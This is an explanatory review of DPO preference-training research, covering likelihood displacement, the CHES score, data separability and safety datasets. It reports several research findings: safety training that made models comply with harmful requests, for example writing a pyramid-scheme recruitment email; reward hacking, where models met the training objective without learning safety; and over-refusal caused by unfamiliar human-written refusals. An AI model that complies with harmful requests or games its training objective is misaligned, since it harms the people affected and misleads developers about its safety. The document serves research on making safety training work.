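A language model picks its next token by comparing its current embedding h with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. Token z gets the score W_z·h, where W_z is its unembedding, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. With one-token answers, a DPO step moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. The score of every token in the vocabulary then changes in proportion to

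W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻).

The vectors for "No" and "Never" presumably share a large component that represents negation. Subtracting one from the other removes much of that component, and the difference can point towards "Yes".

Suppose that unembeddings have two coordinates, the first for negation and the second for everyday wording. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2), so the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" change in proportion to 0, −5 and +4. The table shows the effect of a step half that size.

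| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0 | 60% | 21% |
| Never (rejected) | −2.5 | 10% | 0.3% |
| Yes | +2 | 30% | 78% |

"No" was six times as likely as "Never" and is now about 73 times as likely. The loss has improved a lot, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

Real unembeddings have a similar geometry. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Moving h along this difference therefore does little to raise the logit of "No".

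The example leaves out that DPO also changes the unembeddings, which raises the chosen token's score. Razin and colleagues prove that if the embedding h stayed fixed, the chosen token could never lose probability in this one-token setting. Displacement occurs when the effect of the change in h outweighs the effect of the change in the unembeddings.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, the derivation starts from DPO's gradient. Write g⁺ for ∇log π(y⁺|x) and g⁻ for ∇log π(y⁻|x). A small training step on one pair moves the model in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

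g⁺·(g⁺ − g⁻) = ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻.

The chosen response loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and g⁻ to be longer than g⁺.

Computing these gradients for every pair would be expensive, so Razin and colleagues treat the embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely. Much of g⁺·g⁻ then becomes a sum over pairs of positions, one in each response:

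Σₖ Σⱼ αₖⱼ (hₖ⁺·hⱼ⁻).

Here hₖ⁺ is the embedding from which the model predicts token k of the chosen response, and hⱼ⁻ is the same for token j of the rejected one. The coefficient αₖⱼ lies between −2 and 2 and measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. ‖g⁺‖² contains a sum of the same form, with both positions in the chosen response.

On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets, so Razin and colleagues set them all to 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

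CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

S⁺ is the sum of the chosen response's embeddings, and S⁻ is the sum of the rejected response's. A higher score predicts more displacement. Scoring a dataset takes a single pass through the model and no training.

If S⁺ is (2, 1) and S⁻ is (3, 1), the score is (6 + 1) − (4 + 1) = +2. Replacing the rejected response with one whose sum is (−1, 1) gives (−2 + 1) − (4 + 1) = −6. The first pair is much more likely to cause displacement. The formula sets every coefficient to 1 and omits the unembedding terms, so zero is not an exact boundary and the scores are more useful for ranking pairs.

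CHES also equals S⁺·(S⁻ − S⁺), so it depends on the direction of the difference between the responses as well as its size. Swapping the labels usually changes CHES, but it doesn't change ordinary distance or cosine similarity.

The score also depends on response length. Embeddings from the two responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If the rejected response had the same average embedding as the chosen one but twice as many tokens, its sum would be (4, 2) and the score would be +5. The length-normalised version uses averages instead of sums, so this pair would score 0.

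### Does the score predict displacement?

Razin and colleagues tested the original score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another set of general preference pairs, with the same three models. They ranked the pairs by CHES, took 512 from each of five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained a separate copy of the model on each subset. On UltraFeedback, each step up in CHES score brought more displacement. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one.

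Razin and colleagues ran the same test on edit distance, which earlier work had linked to displacement, and on the inner product between the two responses' last embeddings. Both measures failed, because the chosen responses gained probability in almost all the subsets selected with either one. A developer therefore can't find the risky pairs just by looking for responses that share most of their words or by comparing one embedding from each.

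The failure of edit distance also reduces an apparent conflict with DCRM. DCRM favours pairs with a large reward margin and a small edit distance, but two responses can share most of their words and still have quite different embeddings, so a pair could score well on both measures.

Length may account for part of the result. One of the highest-scoring pairs had a 268-token chosen response and a 564-token rejected one, both explaining how to braid hair. One of the lowest-scoring pairs had a 508-token recipe and a 16-token fragment. Razin and colleagues did not test how well length alone would rank the subsets, so it is unclear how much the embeddings add beyond length.

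### Safety training that made models less safe

The main experiment tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests more often, although both already refused most of them. Razin and colleagues had each model generate two responses to each of 435 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, so the data were on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals always beat non-refusals. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.

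Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's responses were a one-sentence refusal and an offer to help with something else. After DPO, the model wrote the email, presenting the scheme as an "exclusive healthcare community".

Training on 85% of the prompts lowered the refusal rate on those prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. The drops were similar on the held-out prompts. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference.

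The length-normalised CHES score was generally higher for pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals than for pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs with two refusals, and separately only on pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases.

### Comparing the remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The second was to add a supervised term, −λ log π(y⁺|x), to the loss. This adds λ‖g⁺‖² to the change in the chosen response's log-probability, so it always pushes that probability up. The third was to replace the responses with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, which came from a range of models. Each pair had a refusal as the chosen response and a non-refusal as the rejected one.

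The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| With a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |
| Human-labelled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

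Filtering by CHES raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, although the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. Filtering therefore seems to have changed where that probability went more than it prevented the loss. When the rejected response is harmful and the chosen one is a refusal, the probability that the chosen refusal loses may go mostly to other refusals.

The filtered set, 5% of the training data, had only about 18 pairs. One pass over them in batches of 32 would be a single update, compared with about 12 for the full set. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. The experiment did not include a random 5% of the pairs, which would have been a useful comparison. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again.

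The supervised term may have done worse because it applied to all the pairs. When both responses complied with a harmful request, the term trained the model to imitate the chosen response. Dropping such pairs before training might have helped.

The most likely reason the human-labelled responses worked is that they gave every pair a clear contrast. It is hard to be sure, because they also came from other models and Razin and colleagues used a learning rate one-fifth as high. Wang and colleagues later found that preference data from several models can harm safety, which makes the source of the responses a less likely explanation.

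A developer who already has refusal labels could try a simpler filter that drops every pair whose responses are both refusals or both non-refusals. CHES would be more useful for data without such labels.

### Is similarity the real cause?

Displacement also appears outside DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) studies GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Correct answers often became less likely during training, or only slightly more likely. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that redundancy between video frames makes displacement worse in models that process video.

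*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines two of the worst-affected examples from training a model to use a search tool. In one, the correct and incorrect attempts were nearly identical, as Razin and colleagues' theory would predict. In the other, the incorrect attempt was much longer than the correct one and contained a stretch of very unlikely, nonsensical text. Similarity explains this case less well, but the condition g⁺·g⁻ > ‖g⁺‖² could still be met. A long, unlikely response can have a very large gradient g⁻, so even modest similarity to the correct answer may be enough.

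*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the shape of the loss. DPO depends on the logarithms of the two responses' probabilities, and a logarithm changes fastest near zero. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 1% to 0.1% widens the gap between the logarithms as much as raising the chosen response's from 1% to 10%, although the change in probability is only a tenth as large. If the rejected response's probability goes to zero, the loss approaches its minimum even if the chosen response's probability has not risen.

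Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference. Let t be a response's current probability divided by its original one. The standard penalty is the sum of t log t over all responses, weighted by their original probabilities. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Since t log t is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, this narrower penalty favours lowering the probability of each of those responses. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any of them, every optimal solution under this penalty leaves them all with at most 37% of their original probability.

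This result does not depend on how similar the responses are. But it describes an optimal solution, which a short training run may not reach, and it doesn't explain why chosen responses gained probability in Razin and colleagues' low-CHES subsets. The accounts are compatible if DPO's loss allows displacement for any pair and the similarity of the responses helps determine which pairs show the most displacement early in training.

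Pairs can also affect each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair changes the probabilities of related responses in others, and suggests that this could contribute to displacement. Razin and colleagues' theory also allows for this effect, even when the pairs don't contradict each other. CHES can't detect these interactions because it scores each pair separately.

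### Changing the loss instead of the data

Several groups have tried to prevent displacement without discarding pairs. The supervised term is the simplest option, but Cho and colleagues argue that it is hard to tune. With β = 0.1 and a weight of λ = 1, it pushes the chosen response up 20 times as hard as DPO does at the start of training, and about 84 times as hard once the implicit margin reaches 2. Training then becomes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A much smaller λ may fail to prevent displacement. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the best λ was 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama, which suggests that the best value varies between models.

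Cho and colleagues' alternative, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can improve by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces π(y⁻|x) in the loss with

λπ(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ)π₀(y⁻|x),

where λ is now a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, this mixture can never fall below half the rejected response's original probability, so any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response also keeps at least half its original probability, as long as the loss falls at every step.

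*DPO-Shift* (2025) weakens the push against the rejected response by multiplying that response's term in the implicit margin by a number between 0 and 1. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference signal may still contain useful information, even if they are unsuitable for a loss like DPO's. Its method therefore uses them as comparisons to learn about an underlying objective, instead of applying a fixed loss to them.

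Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with (log t)²/2, where t is a response's current probability divided by its original probability. The new function is smallest when the probability hasn't changed. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, β/t replaces the constant β, so if a chosen response falls to half its original probability, its β doubles, which counteracts the decline. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for four epochs, SquaredPO reduced displacement compared with DPO. The two methods performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, but these did not test safety.

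A model can get worse even when the chosen response's probability stays steady. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on preference pairs about financial filings, using a supervised term and probabilities averaged per token. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the growth in the implicit margin came from suppressing the rejected ones. Accuracy fell by 30 points when the model sorted queries into five categories, but by only 0.6 points when it extracted details from a filing and 3.5 points when it wrote a structured tool call. Yuan did not train a version without the supervised term, so the cause of the damage is unknown. The responses in these pairs were easy to tell apart, which suggests that avoiding similar responses would not have prevented the damage.

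There is also little evidence that changing the loss makes models better overall. Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) compared ten loss functions for training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse attacks disguised as harmless requests to use a tool. The standard DPO loss had the highest refusal rate by a strict measure, at 23.9%, about twice the average for the others. The responses in each training pair may have differed clearly, in which case preventing displacement would have helped little.

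### What CHES does not measure

A pair can have a low CHES score even if its label is wrong. If we swap the labels in the earlier low-scoring example, (−1, 1) becomes the chosen sum and (2, 1) the rejected one, and the score is still negative, at −3. If an annotator mistakenly prefers a harmful answer to a refusal, the pair may pass the filter and train the model to comply with harmful requests.

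Developers therefore need a separate check for wrong labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a reward model and found that its preferences matched about 75% of the labels in UltraFeedback. Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did better on almost all benchmarks when trained without the pairs where the reward model's preference differed from the label.

CHES also can't show where the lost probability will go. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how training on a pair changes the probability of any other response, but they could not determine in general which kinds of response gain the most. Two similar recipes might have the same score as two similar refusals, although shifting probability from one recipe to another would probably be harmless. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well,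 but they did not test whether CHES filtering helps there.

They also did not test the filtered models against jailbreaks. The refusal experiment used plain harmful requests, and Luo and Han's tests of GPT-4o showed that a model that refuses those may still comply with disguised ones.

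## What happens when the two responses are too easy to tell apart?

Similar responses can make a model less safe, but making the two responses in each pair as different as possible may not solve the problem. DPO does learn faster from well-separated pairs. However, when Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of building a safety dataset, the models trained on the most separable pairs complied with harmful requests most often. Separability may not be the cause, because those datasets also differed in who wrote the responses and how the pairs were labeled.

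### Why separated data trains faster

In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) analysed DPO on a task simple enough for proofs. They used an Anthropic dataset that has 1,000 statements for each of many traits and beliefs, with half of the statements fitting the trait or belief. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say a given statement. For agreeableness, the chosen response is "Yes" to a statement about treating people with kindness and "No" to one about enjoying arguments. The rejected response is the opposite answer.

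Since every prompt has the same two possible responses, only the statements vary. Im and Li therefore measure the distance between two groups of prompts, those that should get a "Yes" and those that should get a "No". If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are now the average embeddings of these two groups, and d is the number of coordinates, they write the distance as

‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖ = d^Δ.

A larger Δ means the groups are further apart. Δ doesn't measure how easy it is to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, so the results apply to ordinary preference pairs only by analogy.

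The first training step shows why distance matters. Suppose that training changes only the tokens' unembeddings. With a learning rate of η, the first step of DPO adds

(βη/4)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

to the vector for "Yes" and subtracts the same amount from the vector for "No". All statements have equal weight at this point. Those that should get a "Yes" pull its vector towards their embeddings, and the others push it away. If the two averages coincide, the pushes and pulls cancel and the model learns nothing. The average gain in the score of the correct answer is proportional to the square of the distance, so doubling the distance makes the first step four times as effective.

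For later steps, Im and Li prove a bound on how far the matrix of unembeddings, W, can have moved after t steps:

‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ 6β′ηt · d^(Δ − ½),

where β′ is β times the square root of d. The bound holds with high probability if the embeddings are not too large or too spread out, which Im and Li checked for Llama-2-7B. That model's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates. Raising Δ from 0.25 to 0.5 would then increase the distance between the groups from 8 to 64 and make the bound eight times as large.

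An upper bound limits how fast the weights can change, but they may change more slowly. The proof of a second theorem contains a lower bound that also grows with the distance, but it applies only to early training on tightly clustered groups. With 4,096 coordinates, the bound requires the averages to be at most 4 apart, so it doesn't apply to either distance in the example.

The experiments agree with the theory, but they cover only five traits and beliefs. Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on these, from the least separated (belief in average utilitarianism) to the most separated (belief in Buddhism). The weights changed faster and the loss fell faster for the better-separated ones. The loss on new statements followed the same trend when they trained all the model's weights, and the trend also appeared in Mistral-7B. Traits and beliefs can differ in other ways, such as how often they appear in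 the model's pretraining text, so separation may not be the only cause.

### Easy distinctions come first

A preference dataset usually teaches several behaviours at once. Let bᵢ be the difference between the two average embeddings for behaviour i, and b̄ the average of these differences over all the behaviours. The first step moves the weights along b̄, which helps behaviour i in proportion to b̄·bᵢ. Im and Li rescale this to get a priority level,

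Pᵢ = b̄·bᵢ / (‖b̄‖ ‖b*‖),

where b* is the longest of the differences.

Suppose one behaviour has the difference (4, 0) and another has (0, 1). Their average is (2, 0.5), so the first step helps the first behaviour 16 times as much as the second. The two behaviours have priority levels of 0.97 and 0.06. If the second difference were (−1, 1) instead, the average would be (1.5, 0.5) and b̄·b₂ would be −1, so the first step would make the model worse at the second behaviour.

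Im and Li tested this by training on two behaviours at a time. One pair had a large gap in priority, and the loss fell much faster for the higher-priority behaviour. For another pair, with nearly equal priorities, the two losses fell at about the same rate.

Priority describes only the first step, and a behaviour that the model neglects at first can catch up later. As the model learns the easy behaviour, the weight σ(−m) of those examples falls, so the other examples contribute a larger share of the gradient. Catching up is much harder if the same pairs contain both the easy distinction and the difficult one, because learning the easy one lowers the weight of the whole pair.

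To see how this could affect safety training, suppose that every difference vector is (3, 1), where the first coordinate stands for style and the second for safety. A linear reward w·h starts at w = (0, 0), and every training step moves w in the direction (3, 1). By the time w reaches (1.2, 0.4), the margin is 4 and the pair's weight has fallen to 0.018, so learning has nearly stopped. Style accounts for nine-tenths of that margin. For a new pair that differs only in safety, by one unit, the margin is 0.4, which gives the safer response a 60% chance of being preferred. If the training pairs had also differed only in safety, the same training margin would have required w = (0, 4), and the chance would be 98%.

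This example goes beyond Im and Li's results, and a real model can learn much more than one fixed direction. But it shows how a large difference in style could let a model reach a low loss while learning little about safety, even if every label is correct.

### Reversing the labels

DPO also usually moved the embeddings of the two groups of statements further apart and clustered each group more tightly. According to Im and Li's theory, this should make the next round of training faster too, including training on the opposite labels.

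They tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers, then training both the original Llama-2-7B and a copy that had already learned the correct labels. The loss fell much faster in the copy, for both a poorly separated belief and a well-separated one. On HH-RLHF, they trained the model with the normal labels and then with reversed ones. Within 100 steps of reversed training, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses returned nearly to its level before any preference training.

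The HH-RLHF result suggests that later fine-tuning can quickly undo most preference training, but Im and Li did not test whether the model then complied with harmful requests. A faster fall in loss also doesn't mean the copy ends up with worse preferences than the original model, because the copy began with a preference for the correct answers that the original lacked.

The experiment also does not show which dataset a developer should choose. Im and Li compared models with and without preference training, but did not teach the same behaviour with more and less separable data and compare how long it lasted.

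### Seven datasets for the same prompts

Wang and colleagues presented *More is Less* at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. They fine-tuned each of six open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters and from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 50,000 general examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then ran DPO for three epochs on 10,000 pairs, using the same PKU-SafeRLHF prompts each time and varying only the responses and labels.

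The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, averaged over the six models. "Own" means the model being trained. One measure uses GPT-4o to judge the responses, and the other is a keyword test that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What set the label | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
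| Own | Own | Reward model | 14 | 54 |
| Any of 11 models | Any of 11 models | Reward model | 22 | 36 |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | People | 26 | 74 |
| Any of 6 similar models | Any of 6 similar models | Reward model | 28 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | Own | Source | 54 | 77 |
| Larger model, same family | Own | Source | 55 | 85 |
| Original dataset's chosen response | Own | Source | 57 | 86 |

In the last three datasets, the chosen response always came from an outside source, while the model being trained wrote the rejected one. Training loss on these pairs quickly dropped to nearly zero, but the resulting models were by far the least safe. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model improves on its training objective without learning what the developer wanted.

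The differences in ASR did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. Each model's average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness varied by only about 2 percentage points between datasets. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, the model's own responses again led to the lowest ASR.

The results don't include the models' ASR before DPO, which would help explain what went wrong. If the models had learned only to imitate an author's style, their ASR should have stayed about the same. A rise would mean the data had made them less safe.

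### Is moderate separability best?

Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell the chosen responses in each dataset from the rejected ones. When GPT-4o had written the chosen responses, the classifier scored nearly all of them close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0. The scores overlapped much more when the model being trained had written both kinds of response.

They also plotted ASR against the classifier's loss for all six models and every dataset except the human-labelled one. ASR was lowest at moderate loss. Their explanation is that very separable pairs let a model rely on superficial cues, while pairs that overlap heavily give it a safety signal that is too weak or inconsistent. If so, a dataset needs enough contrast for a model to learn from, but not so much that style alone reveals the label.

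This is the most direct evidence linking a probe's result to safety after training, but the plot can't show that separability caused the difference, because separability, authorship and labelling method all changed together. In three of the six datasets, the ones with the highest ASR, the source of a response determined its label, so a classifier could score 100% by recognising the model's own writing.

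The labelling method alone could explain much of the difference in ASR. ASR averaged 23% for the four datasets where people or a reward model compared the responses, and 55% for the three labelled by source. GPT-4o's response to a prompt is not always safer than a smaller model's. If the smaller model refused and GPT-4o gave a careful but informative answer, the pair would train a model away from refusing. Huang and Goyal found that always choosing the same author's response reversed about 30% of a reward model's labels, although their data concerned helpfulness.

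Among the datasets labelled by a reward model, using other models' responses had a smaller effect. ASR was 8 points higher with the pool of 11 models than with the model's own responses, and 14 points higher with the pool of six. So most of the harm from the worst datasets probably came from labelling responses by their source, either because the labels then revealed the author or because some of them were wrong.

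Combining six models in one plot also makes the curve harder to interpret. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had an ASR of 4% or less with each of the four datasets labeled by comparing responses, while both Qwen models had an ASR of at least 27% with every dataset. Differences like these could create a dip in the middle of the plot even if separability had no effect within any single model, or they could hide a real dip. A stronger test would use one model and vary only the separability of its data.

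Wang and colleagues also don't specify whether the classifier took embeddings or some other representation of the text as input, or whether they tested it on new prompts. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the contrast between GPT-4o's responses and the model's own, because a classifier that memorised the labels should have separated both datasets. But the missing details make the exact loss hard to reproduce. A developer couldn't aim for "moderate" loss without knowing the embedding model, the number of examples and the penalty on large weights, which all affect the loss.

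### Length, format and relevance

To find out which cue the models were using, Wang and colleagues modified the dataset that paired the original chosen responses with rejected responses generated by the model itself. The results appear to be for Llama-2-7B, which had an ASR of 51% with the unmodified data.

| Change to the data | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
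| No stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt | 53% |

None of the changes helped. With 100 test requests, the difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 7 points, so even the 9-point rise after removing formatting could be due to chance.

These controls make it unlikely that any one of the three cues alone explains the high ASR. Shortcuts are still possible, because weaker cues could identify the author and the length control matched only the average lengths over the dataset.

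It would help to know whether the changes made the pairs harder to separate. If the classifier's loss stayed close to zero, the controls didn't test the effect of lower separability. If the loss rose and ASR didn't fall, that would be evidence against the shortcut explanation.

### How reliable are the safety figures?

Wang and colleagues tested with the first 100 harmful requests in AdvBench, and they don't mention adding an attack to them. The example they print, "Write a script that can exploit vulnerabilities in a software or operating system", is a plain request. ASR here therefore seems to measure how often a model complies with undisguised requests, although they describe their results as resistance to jailbreaking.

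The results for some of the datasets are shown below by model, as percentages judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Own responses | Pool of 11 models | Labelled by people | GPT-4o against own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 25 | 22 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 30 | 27 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 52 |
| Qwen2-7B | 27 | 30 | 35 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 39 | 41 | 66 |

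The ASR gap between the model's own responses and GPT-4o's is too large to be chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 40 points, more than six times its standard error. Smaller gaps are much less certain. The same model had an ASR of 26% with the pool of six similar models, 10 points more than with its own responses, with a standard error of about 6 points on the difference. The smaller gaps are more convincing because a model's own responses gave it the lowest ASR in all six cases, though these tests used the same 100 requests and so were not fully independent.

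The keyword test gives a different ranking, in which responses from the pool of 11 models did at least as well as the model's own responses for every model, and often much better. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, ASR was 12% with the pool and 68% with its own responses.

Keywords are a poor measure of harm, however. After training on the pool of six models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 had an ASR of 89% when measured by keywords but 3% when judged by GPT-4o. Most of its responses must have been harmless despite lacking a stock refusal phrase. The pool of 11 models included GPT-4o and several large chat models, so training on it may have taught the smaller models to refuse in more conventional phrases. That would lower their keyword ASR without necessarily making them safer.

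GPT-4o's judgments also have problems. In the example about the script, the Llama-2-7B model trained with a larger model's responses listed what such a script should be able to do, including avoiding antivirus software and spreading to other systems, but wrote no code. GPT-4o gave this the highest score for harm, the same score it would presumably give a working program. Some of the difference in ASR may therefore reflect how willing a model sounds more than how much it helps an attacker. A preference for its own style is unlikely to explain the difference, since GPT-4o judged models trained on its own responses to be among the most harmful.

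### Shortcuts or unfamiliar text?

Wang and colleagues blame shortcuts, but their best dataset also had the advantage of being fully on-policy, meaning that the model in training had written both responses. Training on such data changes the probability of responses the model already tends to produce. A response from another source may be so unlikely that making it somewhat more probable hardly affects the model's output.

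Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, found a related problem when they developed a 1.9-billion-parameter model at the Chinese video company Bilibili. They tried two ways of making safety pairs. In one, the chosen response was a refusal written by a person, and the rejected one was the model's own answer. In the other, the chosen response was a refusal the model wrote when instructed to refuse.

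The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning the wording was hard for the model to predict. A perplexity of 20 is the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. According to Li and colleagues, training on these refusals made the model refuse too often and forget some of its earlier abilities. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects, so they used those instead. They don't give figures for the comparison, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

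Their result helps distinguish between the two explanations. A probe could probably tell the model's refusals from its ordinary answers easily, since refusals tend to open with similar phrases. So the pairs were likely both on-policy and highly separable, and they still worked. This is evidence against a general rule that easily separated pairs are bad for safety.

Li and colleagues' model refused too much after training on outside responses, while Wang and colleagues' models refused too little. Every chosen response to a safety prompt in Li's data was a refusal, whereas the chosen response in Wang's data was whatever the outside source had written. Unfamiliar text may make training less predictable, but the direction of the error probably depends on the content of that text.

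Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments further complicate the findings. The table lists them with the others. Its separability entries are estimates, except those for Wang and colleagues' two datasets.

| Safety data | Who wrote it | Easy to separate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, own responses | Model in training | Less so | Lowest ASR |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o against own | Outside model and model in training | Yes | High ASR |
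| Li and colleagues, instructed refusals | Model in training | Probably | Refused unsafe requests, no reported side effects |
| Li and colleagues, human refusals | People and model in training | Probably | Too many refusals |
| Razin and colleagues, own responses | Model in training | Probably not | Refusals fell sharply |
| Razin and colleagues, labelled refusals and non-refusals | Various models | Probably | Refusals did not fall |

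Neither explanation fits every row. On-policy data produced both the safest models and a sharp drop in refusals, and easily separated data produced both good and bad results.

A better predictor may be whether the two responses differ in the way the developer wants the model to learn. Most of Razin and colleagues' on-policy pairs did not contrast refusing with complying, while all their labelled pairs did. When GPT-4o wrote all of Wang and colleagues' chosen responses, the most consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses was who wrote them. The human refusals in Li and colleagues' data are the main exception. Those pairs had the right contrast but produced poor results, and unfamiliar wording remains the best explanation.

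Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that safety training overfits because the model understands one response in a pair better than the other. Their version of DPO uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, to adjust how strongly training acts on each response. They report that this improved safety while keeping general abilities competitive. This imbalance could arise when one response comes from the model and the other from an outside source, but it doesn't require the two to be easy to tell apart.

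### What developers do

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one way to handle the problem. To make safety pairs, NVIDIA had five open models write candidates for both the chosen and the rejected responses, filtered the candidates with a safety classifier, and then picked one pair at random for each prompt. Because any of the models could write either response, knowing which model wrote a response should reveal much less about its label than it did in Wang and colleagues' worst datasets.

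The pairs also cover two kinds of mistake. The rejected response is either an unsafe response to a harmful prompt, paired with a safe one, or an unnecessary refusal of a harmless prompt, paired with a normal answer. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, a model that always preferred refusals would be right only half the time, and it would have to use the prompt to do better. Other shortcuts could remain, since NVIDIA used jailbreak templates to produce some of the unsafe responses and refusal templates to produce the unnecessary refusals, and both may leave recognisable wording.

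NVIDIA's use of preference pairs from other models is consistent with Wang and colleagues' preference for on-policy data, because NVIDIA used the pairs to train a reward model. A reward model only compares responses, so it matters less which model wrote them. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to train the language model on 16 of its own responses to each prompt, scored by the reward model, so this training was on-policy. NVIDIA did not compare this approach with pairs from a single model, so its choice is not evidence that mixing responses from different models improves safety.

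NVIDIA did test DPO separately, on a different problem, where the model sometimes tried to call a tool, such as a Python interpreter, when none was available. NVIDIA had the model write 32 solutions to each of 2,000 maths and science problems and turned them into about 50,000 pairs. When no tools were available, any solution with a tool call counted as bad. After only 50 training steps, the share of responses with such calls fell from 8.3% to 0.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%.

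A tool call is easy to detect, so at least some of these pairs must have been highly separable. This wasn't a problem, because the obvious difference was the behaviour NVIDIA wanted to remove. But the experiment included no comparison with other models' solutions, and it provides little evidence about requests that an attacker has disguised.

Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, mixes the two kinds of data. Its developers sampled five responses to each prompt from the model in training and added the reference responses that came with the dataset (Liquid AI, 2025, *LFM2 Technical Report*). A jury of language models scored them all, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became the chosen and rejected ones. Ties went to the model's own response, to limit the shift away from what it normally writes, so a reference response was chosen only if it scored higher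 than all five of the model's own. This data was for general use, and Liquid AI doesn't report its effect on safety.

### The limits of on-policy data

A model's own responses are useful only if they differ in the right way. Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt half the time. Two independent samples will contain one refusal and one non-refusal in 50% of cases, and five samples will contain at least one of each in 94%. If the model refuses the prompt 90% of the time, these figures fall to 18% and 41%, so as a model becomes safer, more of its pairs compare two refusals.

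This may be why on-policy data worked for Wang and colleagues but not for Razin and colleagues, whose models already refused most harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' models had been through only one round of fine-tuning, so they probably gave a wider mix of safe and unsafe answers for the reward model to choose from. Instructing the model to refuse, as Li and colleagues did, is one way to get both safe and unsafe answers without using another source.

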